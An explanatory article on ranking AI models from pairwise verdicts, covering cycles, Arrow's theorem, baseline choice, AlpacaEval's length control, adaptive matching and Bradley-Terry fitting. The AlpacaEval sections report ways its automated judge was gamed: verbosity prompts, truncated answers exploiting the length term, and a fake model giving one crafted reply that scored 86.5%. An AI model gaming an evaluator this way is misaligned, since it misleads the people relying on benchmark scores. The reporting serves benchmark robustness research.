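# Ranking AI systems from inconsistent pairwise comparisons

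## Why pairwise verdicts may not fit any single ranking

Pairwise comparison ranks things that can't be measured directly by having a judge say which of two is better. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave it a mathematical form in 1927, and chess federations rate their players by a related method. It is now also one of the main ways to compare AI systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots. A judge, either a person or another language model, reads two answers to the same prompt and gives a verdict that one is better or that they are equally good. A formula then turns many such verdicts into one ranking.

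Evaluators compare chatbot answers in pairs mainly because many requests have no answer key. Many have several good answers, as Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*. A judge could still grade each answer from 1 to 10, but one person might give a 7 to an answer that another gives a 5. *SWE-Arena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing models on software engineering, gives the usual argument that choosing between two options introduces less subjective bias than assigning absolute scores. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) disagrees where the judge is a language model, arguing that pairwise comparison amplifies the biases such judges already have.

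Verdicts come in slightly different forms. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, write a prompt, read answers from two models and vote. They can pick either answer, declare a tie, or reject both answers as poor. The site hides the models' names until the vote is in. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) notes that this prevents voters from judging a model by its reputation. AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, uses a language model as the judge instead. Some prompts for such judges forbid ties and require a choice.

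The verdicts on any two models give a win rate, the share of verdicts that one of them won. Readers of a leaderboard assume that each model would beat any model ranked below it, and that a wide gap in score means a lopsided result. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so a leaderboard replaces 190 win rates with twenty scores. This loses no information only if each win rate can be recovered from the two models' scores, which often isn't possible.

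### Four models and a cycle

This example has four models, A, B, C and D, with 100 verdicts on each pair and no ties. Each row of the table shows how many verdicts one model won against each of the others.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 45 | 65 |
| B | 40 | – | 70 | 80 |
| C | 55 | 30 | – | 90 |
| D | 35 | 20 | 10 | – |

Every other model beats D, so D belongs at the bottom. But A beats B 60-40, B beats C 70-30, and C beats A 55-45. These three results form a cycle, and no order of A, B and C agrees with all of them, because whichever model is ranked first has lost to one of the two below it. For the same reason, no model is a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other model head to head. B has the most total wins, 190 out of 300, but it lost to A.

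A set of ratings can hide a cycle completely. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case of rock-paper-scissors. Elo, the rating system from chess, assigns all three moves the same rating and so predicts an even contest between any two, although one always beats the other.

### Chance, presentation order and real cycles

Some cycles arise by chance from sampling. C leads A by only 55-45, and if the two models were equally good, C would still win 55 or more of 100 verdicts about 18% of the time. If three models are exactly equal, the winner of each pair is effectively decided by a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such data sets will contain one, ignoring exact 50-50 splits. Collecting more verdicts makes chance cycles less likely when the models differ in quality, but not when they are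 equal, so statisticians test whether chance could explain a cycle before interpreting it.

Presentation order can also produce a cycle. If a judge always picks the first answer and sees A before B, B before C and C before A, its verdicts will form a cycle that carries no information about the models. Language-model judges also favour one position, though usually less strongly.

Chance and presentation order can produce cycles through measurement error, but a cycle can also correctly describe what the judges think. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic demonstration in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) presents it with three voters. The first ranks the candidates A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a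 cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

The four-model table, including its cycle, could have come from 100 judges who each compared every pair and never contradicted themselves. If 30 of them rank the top three models A, B, C; 25 rank them B, C, A; 30 rank them C, A, B; and 15 rank them B, A, C, then A beats B 60-40, B beats C 70-30 and C beats A 55-45, as in the table. D can be placed in each judge's ranking so that its three results also match.

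A single judge's verdicts can also cycle. Suppose someone cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three. If the answers' rankings on these qualities match the rankings Condorcet's voters gave the candidates, this person's verdicts will cycle. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) make this point about single judges in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* and conclude that cycles need not be error or noise.

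There is evidence that language models' verdicts do not always fit a single ranking. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge pairs of AlpacaEval answers in both orders, and some cycles remained even among the verdicts that didn't change with the order. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to choose between jokes, moral dilemmas, US cities (which is larger?) and isotopes (which has the longer half-life?), presenting every pair in both orders and four wordings. In nearly every case, there were more contradictions than one set of scores plus independent noise could produce, and they remained when the analysis held wording and order fixed.

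Chawla and colleagues explain the contradictions as the result of a model mixing several orderings, each consistent in itself. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to draw on one ordering that places Denver, the 19th largest US city, 41st of 50 and on others that place it third. The evidence for the contradictions is stronger than the evidence for this explanation, since Chawla and colleagues concede that correlated errors could look much the same and that nothing outside the fitted model confirms the orderings. The items compared were not AI systems, so the result is more relevant to language models as judges than to any particular leaderboard.

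### Hard and soft intransitivity

A cycle is the most visible way for win rates to resist a ranking, but there are milder ones. Write p(i, j) for the probability that i beats j, and suppose that i beats or ties j and j beats or ties k, so that p(i, j) and p(j, k) are both at least 1/2. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, give the standard conditions on the remaining pair:

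- Weak stochastic transitivity: p(i, k) ≥ 1/2.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: p(i, k) ≥ the larger of p(i, j) and p(j, k).

The weak condition is the least that guarantees an order, possibly with ties. It says only that i should not lose to k. Under the strong condition i must also beat k by at least as much as either of the smaller steps. Any model that gives each system one score, and lets the win probability rise with the difference between two scores, satisfies the strong condition automatically. (A moderate version, with "smaller" in place of "larger", lies between the two.)

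The most common score model, Bradley-Terry, is stricter. It assumes that the difference between two systems' scores equals the log-odds of one beating the other, which is the natural logarithm of its win rate divided by its loss rate. These differences add up along a chain of comparisons. A's log-odds over B are ln(60/40), or 0.405, and B's over D are ln(80/20), or 1.386. If Bradley-Terry fit these results, A's log-odds over D would be the sum, about 1.79, which is a win rate of 86%, but A's actual win rate over D is 65%.

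The same check works for every set of three models in the example:

| Chain | Win rates along the chain | Strong condition needs at least | Adding log-odds gives | Actual win rate, first against last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| A, B, D | 0.60, 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| B, C, D | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| C, A, D | 0.55, 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.90 |

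A, B and C fail even the weak condition, since 0.45 is below one half. This is hard intransitivity, where the winners form a cycle. The other three sets show soft intransitivity, where the winners fit one order but the win rates do not fit any single set of Bradley-Terry scores. A, B and D fail the strong condition because the first model beats the last by too little, as do B, C and D. C, A and D easily satisfy the strong condition but still do not match the Bradley-Terry prediction, because C beats D by far more than its narrow lead over A would suggest.

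When the only intransitivity is soft, a leaderboard can still order every pair correctly, but its predicted margins will be wrong. Chawla and colleagues tested for shortfalls from the strong condition, so a failure on their test rules out scores with independent noise, but a consistent ranking may still exist.

Xu and colleagues looked for both kinds among AI systems. They compared sets of three models, one instruction at a time. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, transitivity failed on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, it failed on 21% to 23% regardless of the gaps in strength. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, no hard cycle remained among twenty models, probably because the consistent judgments outnumbered the cyclic ones. Soft intransitivity did remain.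 GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, at 0.50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68, so scores would put GPT-4-Turbo at 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus too, but the observed rate was 0.72. The discrepancy is small and the models are old, but four points can decide which of two closely matched systems ranks higher.

### Conflicting criteria and Arrow's theorem

Cycles can arise without a judge. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses results from HELM, a framework that records several measures for each model it tests, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It treats each measure as a voter, so one model beats another if it does better on most of the measures. In Formal Logic, the models rank from best to worst as GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on brevity of output. As with Condorcet's three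 voters, the majority results form a cycle, in which GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4.

A search over combinations of three measures, drawn from six that covered accuracy and efficiency, found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. The cycles arose because the measures capture different things, not because anyone judged badly. An answer key determines accuracy, a clock determines speed, and a byte count determines length, so a more careful evaluator would have found the same conflict.

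The figure of 51 is easy to overinterpret, because one cycle anywhere among some twenty models was enough to count a subject, and the search had many combinations to try. When Gordienko and colleagues fixed smaller sets of models and measures in advance, the majority results formed a proper order in 93.65% of cases, against 66.64% for random rankings. They always did so with three accuracy measures. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, the share fell to 80.84%, as one would expect if conflicting criteria cause cycles.

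One way to rule out cycles is to average each model's rank across the measures, but then the order of two models can depend on a third. When Gordienko and colleagues added one model to a list of fifteen, at least two of the original fifteen changed places in 44 of the 57 subjects.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, no procedure can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one collective ranking while respecting unanimous preferences, giving no single voter the final say, and deciding each pair only by how the voters rank those two. So if a leaderboard method always returns a ranking, treats judges equally, and respects unanimity, the order of two AI models will, on some data, depend on results about a third.

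Ranking may still be possible despite Arrow's theorem, which concerns procedures that must handle every possible pattern of preferences. Real data may never contain the patterns that cause trouble. For instance, if the options lie along a single dimension and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite point, an odd number of voters can never produce a majority cycle. The theorem also assumes that voters only put the options in order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists using richer information, such as grades, as another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

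A ranking method must choose which order to publish when the data are contradictory. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), writing about preferences over a model's answers, observes that any rule that must pick a single target has to break a cycle somewhere. So does a ranking method, which in the running example means deciding which of three real majorities to overrule. The method must also estimate the margin by which one model leads another, and soft intransitivity can make that estimate misleading even when the order is sound. Finally, it should report whether the data support an order at all, which Jiang and colleagues treated as an aim equal to finding the ranking. The answer can be partial. On OpenML, a collection of tests for simpler machine-learning methods, Gordienko and colleagues found a complete majority order in 40 of 80 data sets. In another 21, one method beat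 every rival, but the rest could not be put in order.

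## Choosing opponents and collecting the verdicts

An evaluator makes several choices before any formula turns verdicts into scores. The largest is the match schedule (which models meet and how often). Each model might face a single fixed baseline, a frozen set of reference models (anchors), every other model in a round robin, or opponents picked as results come in. The evaluator also decides whether the judge sees each pair in both orders, whether a verdict is a plain choice or a degree of preference, and whether to allow ties. These choices mostly affect cost and noise if the win rates fit a single set of scores, but they can change the ranking if the win rates don't.

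### How the baseline can change the ranking

The cheapest schedule compares every model with one baseline and ranks them by their win rates against it, with the baseline itself at 50%. Any of the four models in the running example could serve as the baseline:

| Baseline | Win rates against it | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | C 55%, A 50%, B 40%, D 35% | C, A, B, D |
| B | A 60%, B 50%, C 30%, D 20% | A, B, C, D |
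| C | B 70%, C 50%, A 45%, D 10% | B, C, A, D |
| D | C 90%, B 80%, A 65%, D 50% | C, B, A, D |

Four baselines give four rankings and three different winners. Each ranking uses only three of the six pairs. With A as the baseline, for instance, C ranks above B even though B beat C 70-30, a result that this ranking does not use.

This can happen without a cycle. If we remove A, B is a Condorcet winner because it beats both C and D. But with D as the baseline, C still comes first, because C beats D 90-10 and B beats D only 80-20. D is also the worst baseline for the full set, because the ranking it produces contradicts two of the three results among A, B and C, while the ranking from each other baseline contradicts one.

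Ignoring exact ties, every baseline gives the same order if and only if the win rates meet the strong condition from the previous section. Under that condition, a model that beats another also does at least as well against any third model used as the baseline.

### AlpacaEval and length control

AlpacaEval uses a fixed baseline. For each of 805 prompts from five earlier collections, a judge compares the tested model's answer with a stored answer from the baseline. The first version, from 2023, used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's own answers won 95.3% of the time, which left little room to tell stronger models apart. Version 2.0, released in January 2024, used GPT-4-Turbo as both baseline and judge.

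The newer judge names the better answer with a single token, and the software reads the probability the judge gave each option. A verdict can therefore be 0.8 instead of a full win, and the model's win rate is the average verdict over all prompts. The software randomizes the order of the two answers once per prompt and splits the point if the answers are identical. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run takes under three minutes and costs less than $10.

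The documentation also compares automated judges with people, using about 650 prompts with four human verdicts each. The GPT-4 judge agreed with the human majority 69.2% of the time, while a single person agreed with the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. But a rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2% on the same measure, so much of GPT-4's agreement with people could come from both preferring longer answers. A thousand verdicts cost $13.60 from GPT-4 and $300 from people.

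That taste made the test easy to game. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own standard answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. Their remedy is a regression that estimates the effect of length and then removes it. For a tested model m, a baseline b and a prompt x, the predicted probability that m wins is

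logistic( θ(m) − θ(b) + φ · tanh(L / s) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x) )

The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability, and the three parts inside it are:

- θ(m) − θ(b), the general difference in quality between the two models, as the judge sees it.
- φ · tanh(L / s), the effect of length. L is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so once an answer is much longer, extra length adds little. The coefficient φ measures how much length affected the verdicts on this model.
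- (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x), the effect of the prompt. γ(x) measures how hard the prompt is for the baseline, and the ψ terms let models respond differently to that difficulty.

The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all prompts with L set to zero. Suppose a model has a quality difference of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Ignoring the prompt term, its log-odds of winning are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a raw win rate of 59%. At equal length, the log-odds are −0.4 and the win rate drops to 40%.

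A joint regression over all models estimates the prompt difficulties, which then stay fixed. Dubois and colleagues fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry can't change an old score. They also add a penalty that keeps φ small, because without one a developer could cut every bad answer to a few characters and have the losses attributed to length. The penalty only partly prevents this. The trick raised a doctored GPT-4 entry from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

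With length control, instructions to be detailed or concise moved GPT-4-Turbo's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking, which equals 1 when two rankings have the same order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The evidence for that rise is suggestive (p = 0.07), while the gain in resistance to padding is large. The method assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, although a longer answer may be better because it contains more.

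Once fitted, the regression can also predict the win rate between any two models on the leaderboard, even with no verdicts between them, and so the ranking for any other baseline. Suppose D is the baseline in the running example, and leave out length and prompts. B's odds against D are 80/20 and C's are 90/10, so the predicted odds of B beating C are 4/9, or a win rate of 31%. B's actual win rate against C is 70%. The predictions depend on the assumption that the models fit one set of scores, which verdicts against a single baseline can't test.

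### AlpacaEval in 2026

People still use AlpacaEval, but it no longer seems to be maintained. OpenTrain AI's *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a page that tracks the code, dates the last change to 9 August 2025, and a second tracker, beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, lists the project as stale. The default judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, is also no longer available. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that OpenAI shut it off on 26 March 2026. A later list gave the date as 23 October, which has also passed. AlpacaEval stores the baseline's answers, so they are still available, but a new entry needs a substitute judge, and its score isn't comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

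Research on training methods for small models still relies on the test. *AERO* (2026) uses the length-controlled version as its main outside evaluation, *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports scores from the GPT-4-Turbo judge, and *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) goes back to text-davinci-003 as the baseline. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. They note that the close match with Chatbot Arena applies to the default judge and baseline, and they used neither. They also cite a 2025 attack in which a fake model that gave the same crafted reply to every prompt reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

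*LSC-DPO* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It re-scored some published 8-billion-parameter models on Arena-Hard, a similar automatic test, with the newer GPT-4.1 as judge. Every preference-trained model scored below the model it started from, in contrast to the results on AlpacaEval 2.0. *LSC-DPO* responds by keeping AlpacaEval as a main test, but the result could equally mean that the gains on AlpacaEval are specific to that test and its judge.

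Length control has spread beyond AlpacaEval. The second version of Arena-Hard adds a length term when it combines verdicts into scores. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) points out that this adjusts the scores without rerunning the judge.

### Twenty models, twenty baselines

Xu and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline affects rankings on AlpacaEval's prompts. They took 20 models that also appear on Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4-Turbo judge all 190 pairs, in both orders and twice per order, for a total of about 610,000 calls. They then ranked the models 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. Four of the 20 models had the same rank in every list. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two lists.

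These figures may overstate the problem. Two neighbours that swap places both count as unstable, however close they were. Win rates over 805 prompts also have standard errors of one or two percentage points, and some of the models were closer together than that, so noise probably explains part of the movement. Even so, soft intransitivity and noise were enough to reorder most of the list without any hard cycle in the data, much as baseline D put C above B.

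Xu and colleagues measure soft intransitivity using three models' responses to one prompt. They predict each pair's win rate from the win rates of the other two pairs by adding or subtracting log-odds, following the Bradley-Terry model. They then compare each observed rate with its prediction using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. The soft deviation is the average divergence over the three pairs.

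The same calculation can be applied to the total win rates in the running example. The observed and predicted rates are 0.60 and 0.26 for A against B, 0.70 and 0.35 for B against C, and 0.45 and 0.78 for A against C. The average divergence is about 0.06, using natural logarithms. For the 20 real models, with win rates averaged over all prompts, the mean deviation was 0.0004. The example is therefore far more intransitive than AlpacaEval, where the baselines mostly disagree about models of similar strength.

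Single prompts are much noisier, but their rates of intransitivity depend heavily on how ties are counted. The rates in the previous section, which were much higher for GPT-3.5-Turbo than for GPT-4-Turbo, come from counting any averaged preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. Transitivity then fails if A beats B but both tie with C. Without this band, the rates fall to between 0.25% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the weaker judge no longer looks worse. On more than 96% of prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed at least one of its three verdicts when the answers swapped places. Averaging the two orders left many of its preferences near 0.5, so most of its intransitivity is better described as an inability to tell the answers apart.

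A round robin needs no baseline. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry scores to all 190 pairs and compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's, using Spearman and Kendall correlations. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways.

| | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline, raw | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin, raw | 85.4% | 68.4% |
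| Fixed baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% |

With 20 models, a rise in Kendall correlation from 82.1% to 86.3% means that four more of the 190 pairs are in the same order as on Chatbot Arena. Length control alone corrected 18 pairs. The choice of schedule therefore mattered much less for matching Chatbot Arena than the judge's bias towards length, though this comparison used only one set of models. The stronger argument for a round robin is that its ranking doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of opponent.

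### Presentation order, graded verdicts and ties

Evaluators usually deal with a judge that favours one position in one of two ways. The first, used by AlpacaEval, is to randomise the order once for each prompt. Over many prompts the preference then helps each model about half the time, though it still distorts single verdicts. The second is to show each pair in both orders and average the verdicts, which cancels a constant preference on every prompt but requires twice as many judgments.

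With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found that using both orders reduced intransitivity by 17% to 44% compared with random order, with the smallest reduction when all three models were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, using both orders slightly increased intransitivity because of the near-ties described above. When Xu and colleagues kept one randomly chosen call per prompt, the models' overall results formed a hard cycle that was absent from the full data: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. An evaluator who sees such a cycle should therefore check it in both orders before looking for a deeper cause.

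Graded verdicts keep information that plain choices lose. If a judge gives A a probability of 0.55 on every prompt, A's graded win rate is 55%, but its win rate from plain choices is 100%. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reports both, since both are official AlpacaEval 2.0 metrics. The two can give very different margins, but the ranking of systems may hardly change. In Xu and colleagues' round robin without length control, the Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena was 68.4% for graded verdicts and 66.3% for plain choices, a difference of two pairs out of 190. A graded verdict reflects the judge's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would prefer the answer.

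A judge that isn't allowed to declare a tie must pick a winner even when it can't tell which answer is better. If ties are allowed, the scoring method has to account for them. The usual shortcut is to count a tie as half a win for each system, while the Davidson model, a 1970 extension of Bradley-Terry, assigns ties their own probability.

Xu and colleagues report that allowing ties increases intransitivity, but the evidence is mixed. They had GPT-4-Turbo write out its reasoning before judging three closely matched models. Its verdicts were intransitive on 47 of the 805 prompts when it had to pick a winner and on 92 when it could declare a tie. But when near-even averages counted as ties in both conditions, the count was 153 without the tie option and 144 with it. Asking for written reasoning had a clearer effect, making the verdicts less sensitive to order but roughly doubling the number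 of intransitive prompts, from 23 to 47.

### Newer judges

The two judges in that study are old, but newer ones also produce cycles. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) used GPT-5 and M-Prometheus-14B, a smaller model built for judging. Each judge compared all pairs of 20 models on the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, and on four paraphrases of every question. This gave 400 round robins per judge. Huang and colleagues counted the cycles of three and four models in each, including those with some ties. Round robins with more cycles tended to produce rankings further from Chatbot Arena's.

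They then kept only the half with the fewest cycles in each subject category. The average Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from about 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as judge and from 0.83 to 0.86 with M-Prometheus. The filter helped in five of the eight categories for each judge. It treats cycles as a sign of unreliable verdicts, and the average gain suggests that many are. But when a cycle reflects a real conflict between criteria, the filter discards the evidence that no single ranking fits.

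Changing the judge can change win rates even when the ranking stays the same. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models against a GPT-4-Turbo baseline, using GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges. All three judges produced the same order, but Mistral Large's win rate was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself as judge.

### Adaptive matching and anchor models

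In a round robin, every new model must play every model already on the leaderboard, so each addition takes more matches as the leaderboard grows. Xu and colleagues propose a schedule with fewer matches called SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), which borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments and binary search. A new model first meets a randomly chosen opponent on all the prompts. The method then refits the Bradley-Terry scores, picks the unused opponent whose score is closest to the newcomer's, and repeats. On a list of M models, the newcomer plays log₂ M opponents, rounded up, which is seven for a list of 100. In Xu and colleagues' tests, SWIM's rankings matched Chatbot Arena's almost as well as those from a full round robin, and better than those from a fixed baseline.

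SWIM saves comparisons by skipping pairs, and a skipped pair may be the one that completes a cycle. Suppose A, B and D have all been compared with one another and C joins them, so it gets two opponents. If the first is D, C wins 90-10 and moves to the top. The closest model is then A, which has slightly more wins than B, and C beats A 55-45. The final order is C, A, B, D. B would beat C 70-30, but SWIM never compares them, so the data contain no cycle. SWIM works well for placing a model in an existing order but poorly for detecting whether a consistent order exists.

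Adding models to a round robin also changes the scores of those already on the list. A fixed baseline avoids this, but every score then depends on one opponent. An anchor set is a compromise in which every candidate is compared with the same frozen group of models. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) uses 20 anchors to test translation between Japanese and English. Each candidate translates 70 items, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares every translation with those of all 20 anchors. These 1,400 verdicts cost about $7. Each pair is judged only once, in random order.

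Lin and Lensenmayer chose the anchors by hand from nearly 200 models so that their win rates would run from about 2% to 96% in steps of roughly five points. An even spread gives every candidate some opponents near its own level, and these are the most informative because lopsided matchups reveal little about small differences in quality. To score a candidate, they add its verdicts to the stored verdicts between anchors and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the combined data. They never put two candidates into the same fit, so a new candidate can't change an old score. If the anchors change substantially, the test gets a new major version number, and its scores are no longer comparable with earlier ones.

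Anchors reduce the dependence on one opponent but don't remove it. Suppose A and D are the anchors in the running example and B and C are the candidates. C wins 145 of its 200 comparisons with the anchors and B wins 120, so C ranks higher, even though B beats C 70-30. Twenty well-spread anchors make such a reversal less likely than two do, but the candidates are still never compared with each other. Lin and Lensenmayer acknowledge that the scores depend on the anchor set and on the judge. Their scores will therefore have the same problem as AlpacaEval's when Google retires Gemini 2.5 Flash.

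The table shows how many comparisons each schedule requires for M models. In the anchor row, 20 of the M models are anchors. The last column is based on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with every pair judged in both orders.

| Schedule | Pairs of models | Pairs for 100 models | Pairs to add the 101st | Verdicts for 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | M − 1 | 99 | 1 | 160,000 |
| SWIM | roughly M log₂ M | 567 | 7 | 910,000 |
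| 20 anchors | 190 + 20(M − 20) | 1,790 | 20 | 2.9 million |
| Round robin | M(M − 1)/2 | 4,950 | 100 | 8.0 million |

An evaluator can also add opponents without collecting more verdicts by using fewer prompts for each. In an analysis of AlpacaEval's first version, 150 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. Instead of comparing a new model with one baseline on 805 prompts, an evaluator could compare it with five opponents on 161 prompts each. The models in that analysis were far apart, so closely matched ones would need more prompts, but for a first placement, using five opponents is probably better than using one.

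## Fitting Bradley-Terry and Elo scores

Bradley-Terry is the usual way to turn win rates into one score per model, whatever the match schedule. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. The Elo system uses the same formula for the chance of a win, but it updates the two models' ratings after each verdict instead of fitting all the verdicts together. When the win rates don't fit one set of scores, both methods can rank the models differently depending on which pairs met most often. Elo's ranking also depends on which verdicts came last.

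### Likelihood and the best fit

Bradley-Terry gives each model i a score s(i). The probability that i beats j is the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

p(i, j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(i) − s(j))))

A score difference of 0 means an even contest, a difference of 1 means the higher-scored system has a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of 2 means it has an 88% chance.

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the actual verdicts most probable. Let w(i, j) be the number of verdicts i won against j, and n(i, j) the number of verdicts on that pair. If the verdicts are independent, the logarithm of their probability (the log-likelihood) is

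Σ over pairs [ w(i, j) ln p(i, j) + w(j, i) ln p(j, i) ]

A small increase in s(i) changes this sum at a rate equal to i's actual wins minus its expected wins. At the maximum the rate is zero for every model, so

Σ over j of w(i, j) = Σ over j of n(i, j) · p(i, j)

In words, each model's expected total wins equal its observed total wins. A model can still win far more often than predicted against one opponent and far less often against another, as long as the errors cancel.

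Zermelo's method finds the scores using strengths g(i) = exp(s(i)), which all start at 1. Each pass replaces g(i) with i's total wins divided by the sum of n(i, j) / (g(i) + g(j)) over its opponents, and the passes repeat until the strengths converge. In the running example, every divisor is 150 on the first pass, which gives strengths of 1.27 for B, 1.17 for C, 1.13 for A and 0.43 for D. Later passes spread them further apart. Most software gets the same answer from logistic regression, with one row per verdict containing +1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The regression makes it easy to add other terms, such as the style terms that Chatbot Arena uses.

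Bradley-Terry is a strong simplification, but one reason to treat it as the default is that it adds the least structure beyond each model's average result. Among all sets of win probabilities that give each model the same average, Bradley-Terry's has the highest entropy, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) mention in their survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*.

### Connected schedules and finite scores

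Win probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged. Evaluators therefore fix one model's score or set the average score to zero.

The verdicts must also link all the models, directly or through other opponents. If A had met only B, and C had met only D, raising A's and B's scores by the same amount wouldn't affect the fit, so the data couldn't place A relative to C. *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* (Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov, 2024) proves that a connected set of comparisons is necessary and sufficient for a unique solution when each comparison gives a margin, such as a goal difference.

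Fitting finite scores to wins and losses requires more than a connected schedule. If D had lost all 300 of its verdicts, lowering its score would always improve the fit, so its best score would be minus infinity. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for finite scores, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957: however one divides the models into two groups, each group must contain a model that has beaten one in the other. When the data don't meet this condition, a small penalty on large positive or negative scores keeps them finite, but also pulls them closer together.

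For a fixed total number of comparisons, Singh and colleagues found the round robin the most precise of the schedules they examined. A chain, in which each model meets only its neighbours, was the least precise because errors add up along it. By their variance formula, the score difference between the first and last models in a 20-model chain has 19 times the variance it would have in a round robin. If every model is compared only with a fixed baseline, the variance of the difference between two other models is twice the round-robin value, and extra verdicts can make up for this.

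### Ties and the 400-point scale

If ties count as half-wins, the fit treats A's 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties against B as 60 wins and 40 losses. The best-fit scores make each system's expected points equal its observed points. These scores are reasonable, but the usual standard errors are too large, by about 12% for this pair, because results that include ties vary less than wins and losses alone.

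In the Davidson model, the probabilities of a win for i, a win for j and a tie are proportional to g(i), g(j) and ν√(g(i)g(j)), where a larger ν means more ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, i wins with probability g(i) / (g(i) + θg(j)), and a θ above 1 allows for ties between closely matched systems. Both models give each AI system a single score, so neither can represent a cycle.

Leaderboards usually multiply the scores by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and add a constant. On this scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 200 points means a 76% chance of winning, 100 points means 64%, and 10 points means 51.4%. The constant doesn't affect predictions, so a rating of 1200 is meaningful only relative to the other models' ratings.

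### Fitting the four models

With D fixed at 0, the running example gives scores of about 246 for B, 217 for C and 208 for A. The fitted win rates are:

| Pair | Observed | Fitted |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 45% |
| B against C | 70% | 54% |
| A against C | 45% | 49% |
| A against D | 65% | 77% |
| B against D | 80% | 80% |
| C against D | 90% | 78% |

The fit gives A a 45% chance of beating B, although A won 60 of their 100 verdicts. It still matches A's total wins. A's expected wins are about 45 against B, 49 against C and 77 against D, which sum to 170 before rounding, the number A actually won.

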